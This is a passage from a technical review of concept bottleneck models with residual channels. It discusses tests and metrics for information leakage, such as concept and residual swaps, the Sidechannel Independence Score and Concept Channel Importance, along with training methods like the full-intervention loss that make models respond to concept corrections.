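On CUB, whitening and the mutual-information penalty both reach 96% accuracy with true concepts, so their intervention curves would end at the same point. With random concepts, the whitened model still identifies 60% of the birds, while the penalized model identifies only 19%. Correcting concepts raises the ordinary residual model's accuracy by 14 points, which looks good on an intervention curve, but the model loses only 4 points when every concept comes from another bird. These numbers support Zabounidis and colleagues' conclusion that good results with true concepts do not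 establish low leakage.

The third test is worth running because it can reveal a dependence on the residual that random concepts don't show. On the knee X-rays, random concepts reduce the whitened model and the model with the mutual-information penalty to about the same level (0.38 and 0.40), which alone would suggest that both depend fully on the concepts. A random residual, however, lowers the whitened model's score by 15 points and the other model's by only 1. Since the concepts are supposed to be complete here, the whitened model gets information from its residual that the concepts already contain.

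Chance performance needs to be measured by running the random-concept test on a strict CBM, which gives the floor for the comparison. In the OAI rows, the strict CBM gets 0.39 with random concepts, above the 0.25 expected from guessing evenly among four grades of arthritis. This is presumably because some grades are much more common than others, so random concepts are often right by accident. The same would happen with chest films, where most of the thirteen concepts are absent from most films, so another patient's values would largely agree with the patient's own.

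On CIFAR-100 with the ordinary residual, true concepts raise accuracy by 12 points, while random ones lower it by only 1. A head that gives the concepts a small weight could produce both results. Suppose the residual gives shark and dolphin nearly equal scores and rules out tulip. A little evidence for "fish" then makes the head predict shark, but the same amount for "flowers" doesn't change its prediction. The gain from true concepts shows that they can decide close cases, but the model may depend on them for little else.

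The mutual-information model on CIFAR-100 comes close to having a complementary residual. It scores 0.83 with the true superclass and 0.08 with a random one. A random superclass is right about one time in twenty, so a model that got the superclass only from the concepts should score about 0.04. With a random residual, the model scores 0.11, the same as the strict CBM.

Zabounidis and colleagues also trained on a noisier version of CUB, which keeps each photograph's original concept labels instead of giving all birds of a species the same labels by majority vote. The strict CBM reached 0.47, and the four models with residuals reached 0.73 to 0.77. With random concepts, three of those four still reached 0.72 to 0.74, while the mutual-information model fell to 0.54. Zabounidis and colleagues treat these concepts as too noisy to be useful and argue that separating the residual only does harm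 here. But their own criterion compares a strict CBM with chance, and 0.47 is far above the 0.005 expected by chance on 200 species, so the concepts are far from useless. It seems fairer to say that the heads relied on the residual because it made the species easier to predict.

The size of the residual also affects the results, so two methods with residuals of different sizes are hard to compare. On CUB and OAI, accuracy with true concepts fell steadily as the ordinary and decorrelated residuals grew, but whitening and the mutual-information penalty mostly prevented this. On CIFAR-100, the model with an ordinary residual did best at about two units, while the mutual-information model kept improving as its residual grew.

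A weakness of all these swaps is that they produce combinations the head was never trained on, such as the concepts of a sparrow with the residual of a pelican, so its output partly reflects how it extrapolates. Taking all the concepts from one real image at least keeps the concept values consistent with each other.

### Swaps in post-hoc models

The swaps are easy to adapt to post-hoc models, although none of the studies in this section ran its tests on CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR. In PCBM-h, the logit for a film is w · ĉ + b + r(z). The random-concept test replaces ĉ with another film's scores, and the random-residual test replaces r(z) with the other film's residual. Because the terms are added, comparing how much each varies across films gives a good idea of how the tests will turn out. If w · ĉ varies by about 0.3 and r(z) by about 2, swapping the concepts will rarely change a prediction.

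A black box with linear probes has no separate residual, but an experimenter can split its activation vector into the part along the probe directions and the part perpendicular to them, then swap one part between two X-rays. If the prediction follows the perpendicular part, the head is using information that the probes don't read. This would directly test Laguna and colleagues' explanation for why corrections did not improve the black box's predictions on chest X-rays.

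### Removing the residual

A random residual deprives the head of information and also pushes it towards a wrong answer. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary residual model fell to 0.02 with a random residual, below the strict CBM's 0.11, even though it still had its own predicted concepts. Inserting a value that doesn't favour any particular image is a better way to see what a model would predict without its residual.

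Debot and Marra do this with what they call bottleneck mode. They replace the residual's distribution for the current image with its average over the training images. For a residual that is a plain vector, they simplify this to the average vector. The prediction then varies only with the concepts. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of predictions that stay the same:

SIS = E[ 1(y_x = ȳ_x) ]

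Here y_x is the model's usual prediction for image x, ȳ_x is its prediction in bottleneck mode, and 1(·) is 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. A strict CBM scores 1.

For PCBM-h, replacing the residual r(z) with its average is better than setting it to zero. Part of r(z) may be the same for every film, and that part would act like a constant b and carry no information about the patient. Setting r(z) to zero would remove this constant too, which could flip many predictions without showing that they depended on patient information in the residual.

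An estimate from n test images has a sampling error, which Debot and Marra bound with Hoeffding's inequality:

P( |estimate − SIS| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, we set the right side of the bound to 0.05. With 1,000 images, this gives ε ≈ 0.043, so an estimate of 60% means a range of about 56% to 64%. Debot and Marra give a narrower range of 58% to 62%, but the bound gives that range only with about 4,600 images. The MIMIC-CXR test set of Laguna and colleagues, with about 5,400 images, would give a margin of 1.8 points.

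In the two-bit example, the complementary model has no information about U once its residual is set to the average. If it then always picks the same value of U, it agrees with its usual prediction half the time and scores 0.5. The redundant model gives the same class for every image and scores 0.25. The complementary model loses half the possible score even though it uses C as well as any model could. Debot and Marra intend this penalty because, they argue, people can't interpret a residual whatever it contains, so any reliance on it counts against the model. A low score is therefore ambiguous about whether a model uses its concepts, and the random-concept test resolves the ambiguity.

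They tested five kinds of model on MNIST-Addition and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "blond hair". Models trained only for accuracy scored low. Penalizing disagreement between the two modes during training, which the next section covers, could raise the score. In a linear model that predicts whether a face is young, many of the largest weights were on unnamed residual units without the penalty. With the penalty, the large weights moved to concepts such as "gray hair", and accuracy hardly changed (84.75%, against 84.94% without it).

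The score does not depend on how complete the concepts are. If the head puts all its weight on one residual unit, and that unit encodes only information the concepts also contain, the completeness score of Havasi and colleagues can still be 1. This could well happen on the chest X-ray benchmark, where the labelling rule makes any useful residual redundant.

SIS can also overstate how much predictions depend on the concepts, because it measures only whether decisions change. Suppose a model predicts "finding" for 90% of films, and for all of them when its residual is set to the average. The score is 90%, even though the concepts then don't distinguish between films. An evaluator should therefore also report how often the two modes would agree by chance and the change in AUROC.

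Removing the residual does not remove information that has leaked into the soft concept scores, so that information still counts as concept use. Debot and Marra avoid this by thresholding the concept predictions at 0.5 before passing them to the head.

The third problem is that correcting a concept can change whether a prediction depends on the residual. In an earlier example, a PCBM-h had a concept logit of −0.5 and a residual of −2.0 for a film with edema. If the average residual is zero, removing the film's residual leaves the prediction at "no finding", so the film counts as independent of the residual. The radiologist then corrects edema, which adds 1.2. The logit becomes +0.7 without the residual and −1.3 with it, so the two modes now disagree. A comparison of intervention results should give the score before and after correction.

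### Dividing the credit between concepts and residual

SIS doesn't say how much the residual improves the predictions, only how often it changes them. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a ratio, Concept Channel Importance (CCI), based on how much each source reduces the loss. Let v(S) be the average fall in loss when the head receives only the inputs S, compared with receiving no inputs. To withhold an input from a finished head, one can fill it in with stored values from other images. With concepts c and residual r, the credit for the concepts is

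φ_c = ½ v(c) + ½ [ v(c, r) − v(r) ]

This averages two contributions: what the concepts add on their own, and what they add when the head already has the residual. The credit for the residual, φ_r, has the same form with c and r exchanged. The two add up to v(c, r), and the ratio is

CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_r)

A ratio of 1 means that all the credit goes to the concepts. The paper recommends keeping the ratio above 0.5, where the concepts get more credit than the residual.

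This threshold is too strict for the two-bit example. A predictor that gets C right 80% of the time supplies 0.28 bits about the class, and a residual that gets U right 90% of the time supplies 0.53 bits. The complementary model's ratio is therefore 0.28 / 0.81 ≈ 0.34. It fails because its residual supplies more information than its concepts, even though its head makes full use of C. The redundant model's ratio is 0, which is correct because its concepts have no effect.

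In other cases the threshold is too lenient. If the residual duplicates the concepts and the head does equally well with either alone, each gets half the credit and the ratio is 0.5, even though the head would predict just as well without the concepts.

The paper's model has a residual with one number per class. Training drops the whole residual with probability p, so the head predicts from the concepts alone on some batches. Higher dropout raised the ratio on all the datasets, and models with complete concept sets needed less dropout. With almost no dropout, the ratio fell below 0.5. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, models with higher ratios also gained more from corrections.

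Dropout reduced accuracy surprisingly little. In one version of FashionMNIST, the eight concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes", don't distinguish T-shirts from pullovers, and a head trained on their true values reaches 60% accuracy. The model with a residual still matched an ordinary network's accuracy when p was close to 1. With complete concepts, accuracy fell slightly at high dropout.

These results give the accuracy each selected model loses when either the concepts or the residual is shuffled among the test images. Shuffling is nearly the same test as random replacement.

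| Dataset | Accuracy | CCI | Loss from shuffling concepts | Loss from shuffling residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, incomplete concepts | 92.4% | 0.80 | 59 points | 35 points |
| FashionMNIST, complete concepts | 92.4% | 0.94 | 72 points | 3 points |
| CUB | 72.9% | 0.96 | 72 points | 1 point |
| CelebA, predicting a smile | 80.9% | 0.92 | 30 points | 1 point |

The first row is a good reason not to report the ratio alone. The same design reaches only 57.1% without a residual, even though a ratio of 0.80 suggests that the residual hardly matters. Shuffling removes 35 points, almost exactly what the residual adds.

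The two measures also imply that a model needs different amounts of dropout. The concepts became more important than the residual on the shuffling measure at p of about 0.75 with incomplete concepts and 0.3 with complete ones. The ratio crossed its threshold at lower dropout. Someone who tunes dropout by the ratio may therefore choose a model in which a wrong residual still harms predictions more than wrong concepts do.

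The bird result is much better than Zabounidis and colleagues' results on CUB, where even the best residual model lost 32 points when given a random residual. Some of the difference could be leakage into the concept scores. Zabounidis and colleagues kept the target loss away from the concept predictor, while this model trained everything jointly and passed on soft scores. A model with hard concepts predicted more of the bird concepts correctly than this one (94%, against 87%) but classified fewer birds correctly (67.0%, against 72.9%). When dropout makes the residual unreliable, joint training can move the same information into the concept scores, and it will then count as concept information in both the ratio and the shuffling test.

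In another experiment on CUB, the researchers removed whole groups of related concepts, such as all the tail colours. Accuracy stayed nearly the same with up to 55% of the concepts gone, but the ratio shows that the residual was compensating for the missing concepts. With a dropout of 0.1, the ratio fell below 0.5 once about 40% of the concepts were missing, while with a dropout of 0.8 it stayed above 0.5 even when only a tenth of them were left.

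They also checked which classes use the residual. When the FashionMNIST concepts were incomplete, the residual's output was nearly constant for classes that the concepts identify, such as trousers, but varied a lot for shirts and T-shirts. A complementary residual should behave this way. The check takes a few minutes for any model with one residual output per class.

### Supplying deliberately wrong concepts

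Deliberately wrong concept values make a harsher test than random ones, which are sometimes right. In the two-bit example, supplying the wrong C reduces the accuracy of both the concept-only model and the complementary model to 0, while the redundant model's accuracy stays at 0.72.

Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, plotted curves on CUB, AwA2 and CelebA as they replaced more and more concepts with either true or corrupted values. They compared a CBM, a concept embedding model (CEM), and a CBM trained to group the network's image filters by concept. A CEM represents each concept by a vector computed from the image, and a correction only chooses between two such vectors. The CEM has no separate residual, but image information still reaches the head through the vectors.

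On all three datasets, the CEM gained less from true concepts than the other two models. The CBM with grouped filters also lost more than the CEM when the concepts were wrong. Huang and colleagues consider this consistent with the grouped-filter CBM bypassing the concepts less, since a head that relies on other information should react weakly to both true and wrong concepts.

They warn, however, that the response to interventions is not a direct measure of leakage, and the two-bit example shows why. The complementary model goes from 0.90 with the right concept to 0 with the wrong one, the largest response in the example, yet it gets all its information about U from the residual. A strong response in both directions therefore proves that the concepts matter, but it doesn't limit how much the residual matters.

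Huang and colleagues also link a strong response to a high "concept integrity score", which measures how well the filters for each concept cluster together. Their results only partly support this link, because the ordinary CBM has a lower score than their own model on every dataset (0.50 against 0.62 on CUB) but gains at least as much from true concepts. Each curve also comes from a single training run.

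Setting many concepts to wrong values at once can also describe an impossible patient. Reversing all thirteen labels of a healthy chest film, for example, would indicate every abnormality plus a support device. A sharp drop in performance may then result from this impossible combination. Corrupting one or two concepts at a time, or inserting the concept values of a real film with a different target, mostly avoids the problem.

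### Estimating the information directly

The tests so far change the head's inputs and measure the effect on its output. Mutual information estimates instead measure what information a concept score or a residual contains, whether or not the head uses it. They can show which concept carries the extra information and can reveal a redundant residual before a change in the data or a retrained head makes the redundancy matter.

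Leakage and mutual information estimates also agree reasonably well with how models behave when their concepts are corrected. On six synthetic datasets, Parisini and colleagues found correlations of 0.54 to 0.84 between their concepts-task leakage score and how far a fully corrected model fell short of a head trained separately on true concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues estimated the mutual information between concepts and residual after training. For CIFAR-100 models with residuals of 8 to 32 units, it explained 79% to 88% of the variance in accuracy with true concepts, while linear correlation explained at most 13%. On CUB, neither mutual information nor linear correlation was clearly better.

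The estimates are hard to trust. Parisini and colleagues use an estimator based on distances between neighbouring data points, and they note that its bias depends on the number of dimensions. It is therefore unsafe to compare a concept label, which has one dimension, with a residual that has 64. The estimator of Zabounidis and colleagues depends on the second network q. If q fails to learn how the residual depends on the concepts, matching and mismatched pairs get the same average, and the estimate is close to zero however much the residual leaks.

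It is also unclear what value to aim for. Zabounidis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how low an estimate has to be to prevent leakage on a given dataset. Zero may be the wrong target. Suppose pneumothorax is missing from the concept list and the residual detects it. Patients with a pneumothorax often have a chest tube, so the residual also carries information about the concept "support devices", even though it is working as a complementary residual should.

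### What a fair comparison should report

The importance ratio, the wrong-concept test and the information estimates are useful extras. A comparison between models with and without a residual needs at least the following, all on the same test images:

- Performance before correction, after full correction and at several points between, as numbers and not only as a plot, with the same order of corrections for every model.
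- Each model's accuracy on the concepts before correction, and the number of concept-labelled images it learned from.
- The concept-only reference, from the best of several heads trained on true concepts.
- A second intervention curve for each residual model, with its residual held at the average.
- Performance with random concepts and with a random residual, next to the strict CBM's performance with random concepts.
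- Performance with true concepts and a random residual, to set against the concept-only reference.
- The Sidechannel Independence Score before and after full correction, with the agreement to expect by chance.
- The spread of every result over several training runs, and the sampling error that comes from the size of the test set.

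## Training residual models to respond to corrections

Joint training optimizes a hybrid CBM for accurate predictions and accurate concepts, but not for making the predictions depend on the concepts. If the extra units already carry enough information to predict the label, the head can make little use of the concept units, and correcting a concept then barely changes the prediction.

### Why the concept units can end up idle

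Suppose the edema unit of a hybrid CBM outputs an estimate ĉ, one of the extra units outputs the same number, r = ĉ, and the head computes wĉ + vr. If the best total weight is 1.8, then w = 1.8 with v = 0 gives the same loss on every training film as w = 0 with v = 1.8. The two solutions differ only when someone corrects ĉ. Raising it by one unit while r stays fixed adds 1.8 to the logit in the first case and nothing in the second. Joint training includes no corrections, so its loss does not favor the first solution.

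The more copies of a concept the residual contains, the less weight the concept's own unit gets. Gradient descent gives identical inputs identical updates, so weights that start out equal stay equal. The edema unit gets a weight of 0.9 with one copy, 0.086 with 20 and 0.004 with 500. Real residual units are not exact copies, but experiments show a similar dependence on the size of the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga trained hybrid CBMs on the CUB birds with only 22 of the 112 concepts. Models with a small residual still responded to corrections, but one with 500 extra units did not improve. With all 112 concepts, a model of that size did respond, though less than a strict CBM.

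The remedy is to put corrections into training. If the true value of edema goes into the concept unit while the extra unit keeps its estimate from the film, the two inputs differ wherever the estimate is wrong. On those films, weight on the concept unit lowers the loss and weight on the extra unit raises it, so training now moves weight to the concept unit. (Residual dropout, as in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, and decorrelation penalties work on the residual instead, by making it less reliable or less redundant.)

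### Sufficiency and localisation

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when a model's representation meets two conditions:

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

C̄ᵢ is the part of concept i's representation that a correction overwrites, and Rᵢ is the part it leaves unchanged. R is all the Rᵢ together, and the subscript −i means every concept except i. In a hybrid CBM, C̄ᵢ is the concept unit, and the extra units form one residual that all the concepts share.

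Sufficiency means that, once the true concepts are known, the residual provides as much information about the target as the whole image does. Localisation means that each concept unit provides information about the target that the head can't get from the residual or the other concept units. The amount should match how much the true concept adds to what the other true concepts provide about the target.

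In the two-bit example, the class consists of a named bit C and an unnamed bit U. If the image determines U, the right side of the sufficiency condition is 1 bit. A residual that gets U right 90% of the time supplies 0.53 bits, about half the amount needed for sufficiency. For localisation, the true concept supplies 1 bit. The concept unit in the complementary model supplies only 0.28 bits because it is right 80% of the time. In the redundant model, if the residual repeats the concept unit's estimate, the unit adds no information and the left side of the localisation condition is 0. A model can therefore fall short on localisation either because its residual duplicates the concepts or because its concept predictor makes mistakes.

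If the labels in the chest X-ray benchmark follow their published rule, any residual is sufficient, so whether leakage is benign there depends only on localisation.

Both conditions describe where information is held, but not how the head uses it. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that a hybrid CBM can meet both and still ignore corrections. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that corrections can increase the loss even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds.

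### The full-intervention loss

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. It is the target loss after every concept has its true value:

L_int = E[ L( f(c, ψ(x)), y ) ]

The total loss is the usual joint loss plus λ_int times L_int. Computing L_int takes one more pass through the head, which lengthened one model's training by about 10%. A strict CBM has no ψ(x), so L_int is the same loss that independent training uses to fit the head.

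A short proof connects the loss to sufficiency. With cross-entropy, the lowest loss that any head can reach from the inputs C and R is H(Y | C, R), the uncertainty about the target that remains once both are known. This splits into two parts:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training can't change H(Y | C), which depends only on the data. Lowering the loss therefore means raising I(Y; R | C), which can't exceed I(Y; X | C) because the residual is computed from the image. The proof assumes that the head is flexible enough to express the true probabilities and that, after a full correction, it receives only the true concepts and the residual.

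The proof does not cover localisation. I(Y; R | C) measures the information about Y that the residual adds to the true concepts, so it stays the same if the residual also contains a copy of every concept. A redundant residual can therefore reach the minimum of L_int as well as a complementary one can.

Espinosa Zarlenga offers a hypothesis to close this gap. Gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, and he argues that it is simpler for a network to read each concept from the unit that corrections change than to encode it a second time elsewhere. To test this, he took an ordinary network with no concept loss and trained it with L_int, treating 22 units in its second-to-last layer as concept units. The network became responsive to corrections, and each chosen unit came to predict its concept, with a mean AUROC of 80.8%. This makes sense because once the head has learned to read wing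 colour from a particular unit, the lower layers can reduce the ordinary loss by encoding wing colour there. Training did use the true concept labels, though, since L_int inserts them.

That experiment shows that concept information moves into the right units, but not that it leaves the residual, and earlier results suggest that it often stays there. Zabounidis and colleagues always gave the head the true concepts in training, so their target loss was already a full-intervention loss. Yet on CUB, their model with an ordinary residual still classified most birds correctly when its concepts came from a different bird. As the edema example showed, the ordinary task loss that Espinosa Zarlenga keeps alongside L_int doesn't discourage copies of concept information in the residual.

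### Random interventions and fine-tuning

Some models had trained on corrections before anyone wrote down L_int. In a CEM, which represents each concept by a vector, training replaces each predicted concept with its true value with some probability p. This procedure is called RandInt. Its loss is an average over random sets S of corrected concepts:

E_S [ L( f(ĉ with the concepts in S corrected, ψ(x)), y ) ]

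At p = 1, RandInt is the same as L_int. CEMs usually use p = 0.25, so with 22 concepts an image gets 5.5 corrections on average and practically never all 22. RandInt therefore only loosely approximates L_int. It encourages the head to use true concept values mostly in the middle of the intervention curve, whereas L_int trains only the right end, where all concepts are corrected.

RandInt doesn't work equally well in every architecture. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), which introduced it, warns that in a plain CBM it acts like dropout on the concept units. If the concepts are incomplete, the head may learn to depend less on any one of them. CEMs responded better to corrections than hybrid CBMs when both were trained with RandInt.

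Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried a steadier version. For each image, they corrected a fixed number of random concepts, repeated this several times and averaged the losses. They froze a CBM already trained on the CUB bird dataset and trained only an added module that predicts how its concepts vary together, so that correcting one concept also updates the others. The area under the intervention curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.955 for the original CBM, 0.968 with the module trained without corrections and 0.970 with the module trained on them. Most of the gain therefore came from adding the module, and training it on corrections took 19 times as long as training it without them.

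Fine-tuning for intervenability, the method of Laguna and colleagues, also minimises the target loss after random corrections. But it trains only the head, so it cannot add missing information to the activations or remove a second copy of the edema information. L_int also trains the layers that produce the residual.

Post-hoc models can also be trained with L_int. Espinosa Zarlenga applied it to post-hoc CBMs with and without a residual, again using 22 bird concepts, and the plots show both responding better to corrections. This is consistent with the PCBM-h equations, because training on corrected concepts changes the concept weights, which determine how much a correction changes the output.

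### Twenty-two concepts and 500 extra units

The main test of L_int uses the large hybrid CBM that had not responded to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga used a linear head and kept 7 of the 28 groups of bird concepts, such as bill shape, which left 22 concepts for 200 species. He chose λ_int = 5 using the area under the intervention curve on validation images and compared the result with an independently trained CBM.

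| Model | Accuracy before correction | Mean concept AUROC | Shared top-five units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 47.61% | 93.90% | 4.45 (between two training runs) |
| Hybrid CBM with L_int | 73.31% | 93.65% | 4.31 |
| Hybrid CBM without L_int | not reported as a number | not reported as a number | 2.01 |

The last column comes from a comparison of weights discussed below.

With L_int, the hybrid CBM's accuracy rose as he corrected concepts, and after several corrections it passed the end point of the independent CBM.

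He also interprets the larger area under the hybrid's curve as higher intervenability, but part of that area comes from the hybrid starting 26 points higher. In the experiments of Marcou and colleagues, also with 22 CUB concepts, a linear head on the true concepts reached 84.9%. If the independent CBM ends near that figure, it gains about 37 points from corrections, whereas the hybrid starts at 73.3% and can't gain more than 27. Comparing the same hybrid CBM with and without L_int isolates the effect of the training method, and the curve rises only with L_int.

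The 26-point head start also needs reinterpreting, because perfect values for the 22 concepts would give 84.9% accuracy. Missing concepts therefore account for only about 15 points of the independent CBM's error, and the remaining 37 points come from mistakes in predicting the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, however, attributes the model's low accuracy to incomplete concepts. Before any correction, the residual may help largely by compensating for mispredicted concepts, and not only by supplying missing ones.

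L_int also made hybrid CBMs responsive to corrections on CIFAR-10 with 143 automatically generated concepts, on AwA2 with 9 of its 85 concepts, and on CUB with all 312 of its noisy original attributes. On SUN, a scene dataset with 717 classes and about 20 images per class, L_int was tested with and without heavy dropout on the residual, which was meant to keep the extra units from memorising the training images.

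### Whether leakage makes a model less interpretable

Espinosa Zarlenga uses the bird model to argue that leakage need not reduce interpretability. Researchers have no agreed measure of interpretability, so he checks what they usually report: concept accuracy, the response to corrections and the weights of the head. He finds that the hybrid CBM does about as well as the strict one, or better, on all three. He argues that anyone who still calls the hybrid less interpretable should define interpretability, so that an experiment could refute the claim.

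To compare the weights, he took the five units with the largest weights for each species. In the independent CBM these come from 22 concept units, and in the hybrid from 522 units of both kinds. On average the two models shared 4.31 of the five, almost as many as two independent CBMs from different training runs. Without L_int, the hybrid shared only 2.01. The result also held for longer and shorter lists. This is good evidence that L_int teaches the head to give weight to the concepts a strict CBM would use.

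Ranking individual weights doesn't show how much the 500 residual units matter together. Suppose five concept units each have a weight of 1, the 500 residual units each have a weight of 0.1, and all of them vary independently by the same amount. Each group then moves the logit by about 2.2 times that amount (√5 × 1 and √500 × 0.1), although no residual unit comes near the top five. Residual units may also vary more than concept units, because they have no limit while concept units stay between 0 and 1, so even a small weight on a residual unit can have a large effect.

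The test also doesn't show what the units encode. The residual may encode wing colour too, and a concept unit may encode more than its concept. Replacing the residual with another bird's, or with its average, would directly measure how much the model depends on it. The accuracies already suggest that the model depends on it heavily, since the hybrid CBM predicts the concepts no better than the independent one but classifies species far more accurately.

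Almudévar and colleagues call a unit interpretable if its concept fully explains its value, a definition that the hybrid's measures don't address. To check this, they left some attributes of each image out of the concept list and measured how much of the uncertainty about those attributes the model's representation removes, beyond what the true concepts reveal. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered images of simple coloured objects, an ordinary CBM removed 18% of that uncertainty. They then built a CBM with a penalty on anything in a unit that its concept label can't predict. At the strongest setting, the figure fell to 0%, but target accuracy also fell, from 100% to 30%. On CUB, the same setting lowered the figure from 3.8% to 2.4% and accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%.

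Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy is no flaw, because it means that the predictions rely less on unnamed information. Few users would accept 30% for that reason, and Espinosa Zarlenga's complaint that leak-free models are impractical applies well here. But Almudévar and colleagues propose to fix the low accuracy in later work by adding a separate variable for useful information outside the concepts, which would be a residual. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since both would keep this information out of the concept units and put it elsewhere.

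Parisini and colleagues give a stronger reason to distrust the usual measures. They trained two soft CBMs on a synthetic image dataset, one with a tenth of the other's concept supervision. Both predicted every concept and target correctly, with perfect concept AUROC. After full correction, the model with less supervision lost 67 points of accuracy, while the other lost none. The hybrid's 93.65% is therefore very weak evidence that its concepts work as they should.

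In that case the corrections exposed the problem, and the hybrid CBM passes such a test. But a model can pass and still leak information. CEMs trained with RandInt also respond to corrections, yet Parisini and colleagues found that the vectors for a concept formed clusters according to the target label at every setting they tried. Stronger concept supervision and more frequent interventions during training increased the information that each vector held about the other concepts.

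Critics object that a person who reads the concept scores of a leaky model can't reconstruct its prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this is true of any model with incomplete concepts, even one that does not leak. That is not true of a hard CBM with a simple head, because anyone can apply the head's weights to the concept values and get the model's prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. Incomplete concepts in such a model can't fully explain the true species, but they still explain the model's prediction. With 500 extra units, a person can recompute only part of the sum that produces the prediction. This is a loss of interpretability, by a definition that an experiment could test, and L_int does not undo it.

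He argues more convincingly that a partial explanation is still useful, especially if the alternative misidentifies more than half the birds. He also grants that leaky models may fail when the data change, or may learn misleading shortcuts, but treats shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion for medical and other high-risk uses. They advise training several heads on the true concepts first. If none is accurate enough and no further concept labels are available, they would not use a concept-based model for the task.

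### Letting a correction change the residual

In all the models above, a mistake in the residual remains after a concept is corrected, and training can only teach the head to give the residual less weight. Marcou and colleagues' Residual Stochastic CBM changes this by treating the concepts and the residual as uncertain quantities that vary together, so information about one also changes the estimate of the other.

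For each image, the model predicts logits for the concepts, z_c, and for the residual units, z_r. It gives each group a mean (μ_c and μ_r) and predicts a covariance matrix Σ that describes how their errors go together. All the logits follow one joint Gaussian distribution. When a person supplies the concepts, the standard rule for conditioning a Gaussian updates the residual:

new mean of z_r = μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c′ − μ_c)

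new covariance of z_r = Σ_rr − Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cr

Here z_c′ holds the corrected concept logits, Σ_cc and Σ_rr are the blocks of Σ within the concepts and within the residual units, and Σ_rc and Σ_cr are the blocks between the two groups. The model then converts the logits into probabilities and draws a 0 or 1 for each residual unit. The head receives these draws together with the corrected concepts. If a person corrects only some concepts, the same rule also updates the others, as in the model of Hoffmann and colleagues.

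For example, suppose a model has one concept, edema, and one residual unit. For a film that shows edema, the model predicts a mean logit of −1 for the concept and −0.8 for the residual unit. Both logits have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. The radiologist marks edema as present, which the model converts to a logit of 2. The concept's logit rises by 3, so the residual unit's mean logit rises by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, from −0.8 to 1.0. Its variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. At the mean logits, the probability that the residual unit is on rises from 0.31 to 0.73.

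Now suppose the head relies mostly on the residual, with a weight of 0.3 on edema and 1.5 on the residual unit. In an ordinary hybrid CBM, changing edema from 0.27 to 1 would add 0.22 to the target's logit. Here the correction also changes the residual, which adds another 0.63 on average, for a total of about 0.85.

If the covariance between the residual and the corrected concept is zero, the residual doesn't move and the model behaves like an ordinary hybrid CBM. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen even when the residual tracks a concept closely from one image to the next. The predicted means may account for the entire link, leaving no covariance within a single image. A residual unit that duplicates edema in this way would still be wrong after edema is corrected, so the method doesn't guarantee a repair when the residual duplicates a concept, which is when a repair is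 most needed.

Rare concepts could also cause difficulty. The model translates "present" into the 95th percentile of the concept's predicted probabilities over the training set. For a label as rare as "pleural other" in CheXpert (1.3% of studies), the film at that percentile would probably not show the finding. Marking the finding as present might then barely move the residual, or move it in the wrong direction. Marcou and colleagues tested the model on bird and animal datasets, not on chest X-rays.

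They trained it with a 20-unit residual, with and without L_int. In their version of the loss, the residual is first updated to fit the true concepts. These accuracies were measured before any correction and averaged over three training runs. The stochastic CBM is the same kind of model without a residual.

| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
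| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Hard CBM | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic CBM | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| CEM | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual Stochastic CBM without L_int | 70.9% | 64.4% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual Stochastic CBM with L_int | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

The residual raised accuracy by 15 to 23 points over the stochastic CBM when the concepts were incomplete, whether or not training included L_int, but made little difference when they were complete. Adding L_int raised accuracy noticeably only on CUB with 22 concepts, by about 4 points.

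L_int has its main effect after corrections. The model trained with it responded more strongly than the one trained without it on every dataset, most of all on CUB with 22 concepts, where it also did better than the CEM when there were few corrections. On AwA2 with all 85 concepts, however, it stayed below the reference of 100% even after full correction. A linear head can identify the animal from the true concepts in that dataset, so the shortfall must come from how the trained head combines the concepts with the residual.

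The most informative experiment enlarged the residual from 20 units to 500, on CUB with 22 concepts. The model trained with L_int responded to corrections about as well as it had with the smaller residual. Without L_int, accuracy hardly changed however many concepts were corrected, although each correction still updated the residual through the Gaussian. Concept AUROC improved in much the same way in both models, so worse concept values don't explain the difference. At this size, the Gaussian update alone was not enough to make the model responsive.

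It remains unclear how much the update contributes when L_int is present, because Marcou and colleagues did not compare their model with a hybrid CBM trained on the same loss, or with their own model when the residual stays fixed during corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid CBM, which has no such update, also became responsive with 500 units. The update also requires a covariance matrix that grows with the square of the number of units. For 22 concepts, the matrix has 903 distinct entries per image with 20 residual units and about 136,500 with 500.

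## When correcting a concept makes the prediction worse

Training on corrections makes a head respond to them, but the response can move the prediction in the wrong direction. Replacing a predicted concept with its true value can raise the error because the head never learned to use true values, because the residual no longer fits the corrected concept, or because the image differs from the training images. An intervention curve averages the predictions that get worse with those that improve, so it can rise even when many individual predictions get worse.

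### True values that the head has not learned to use

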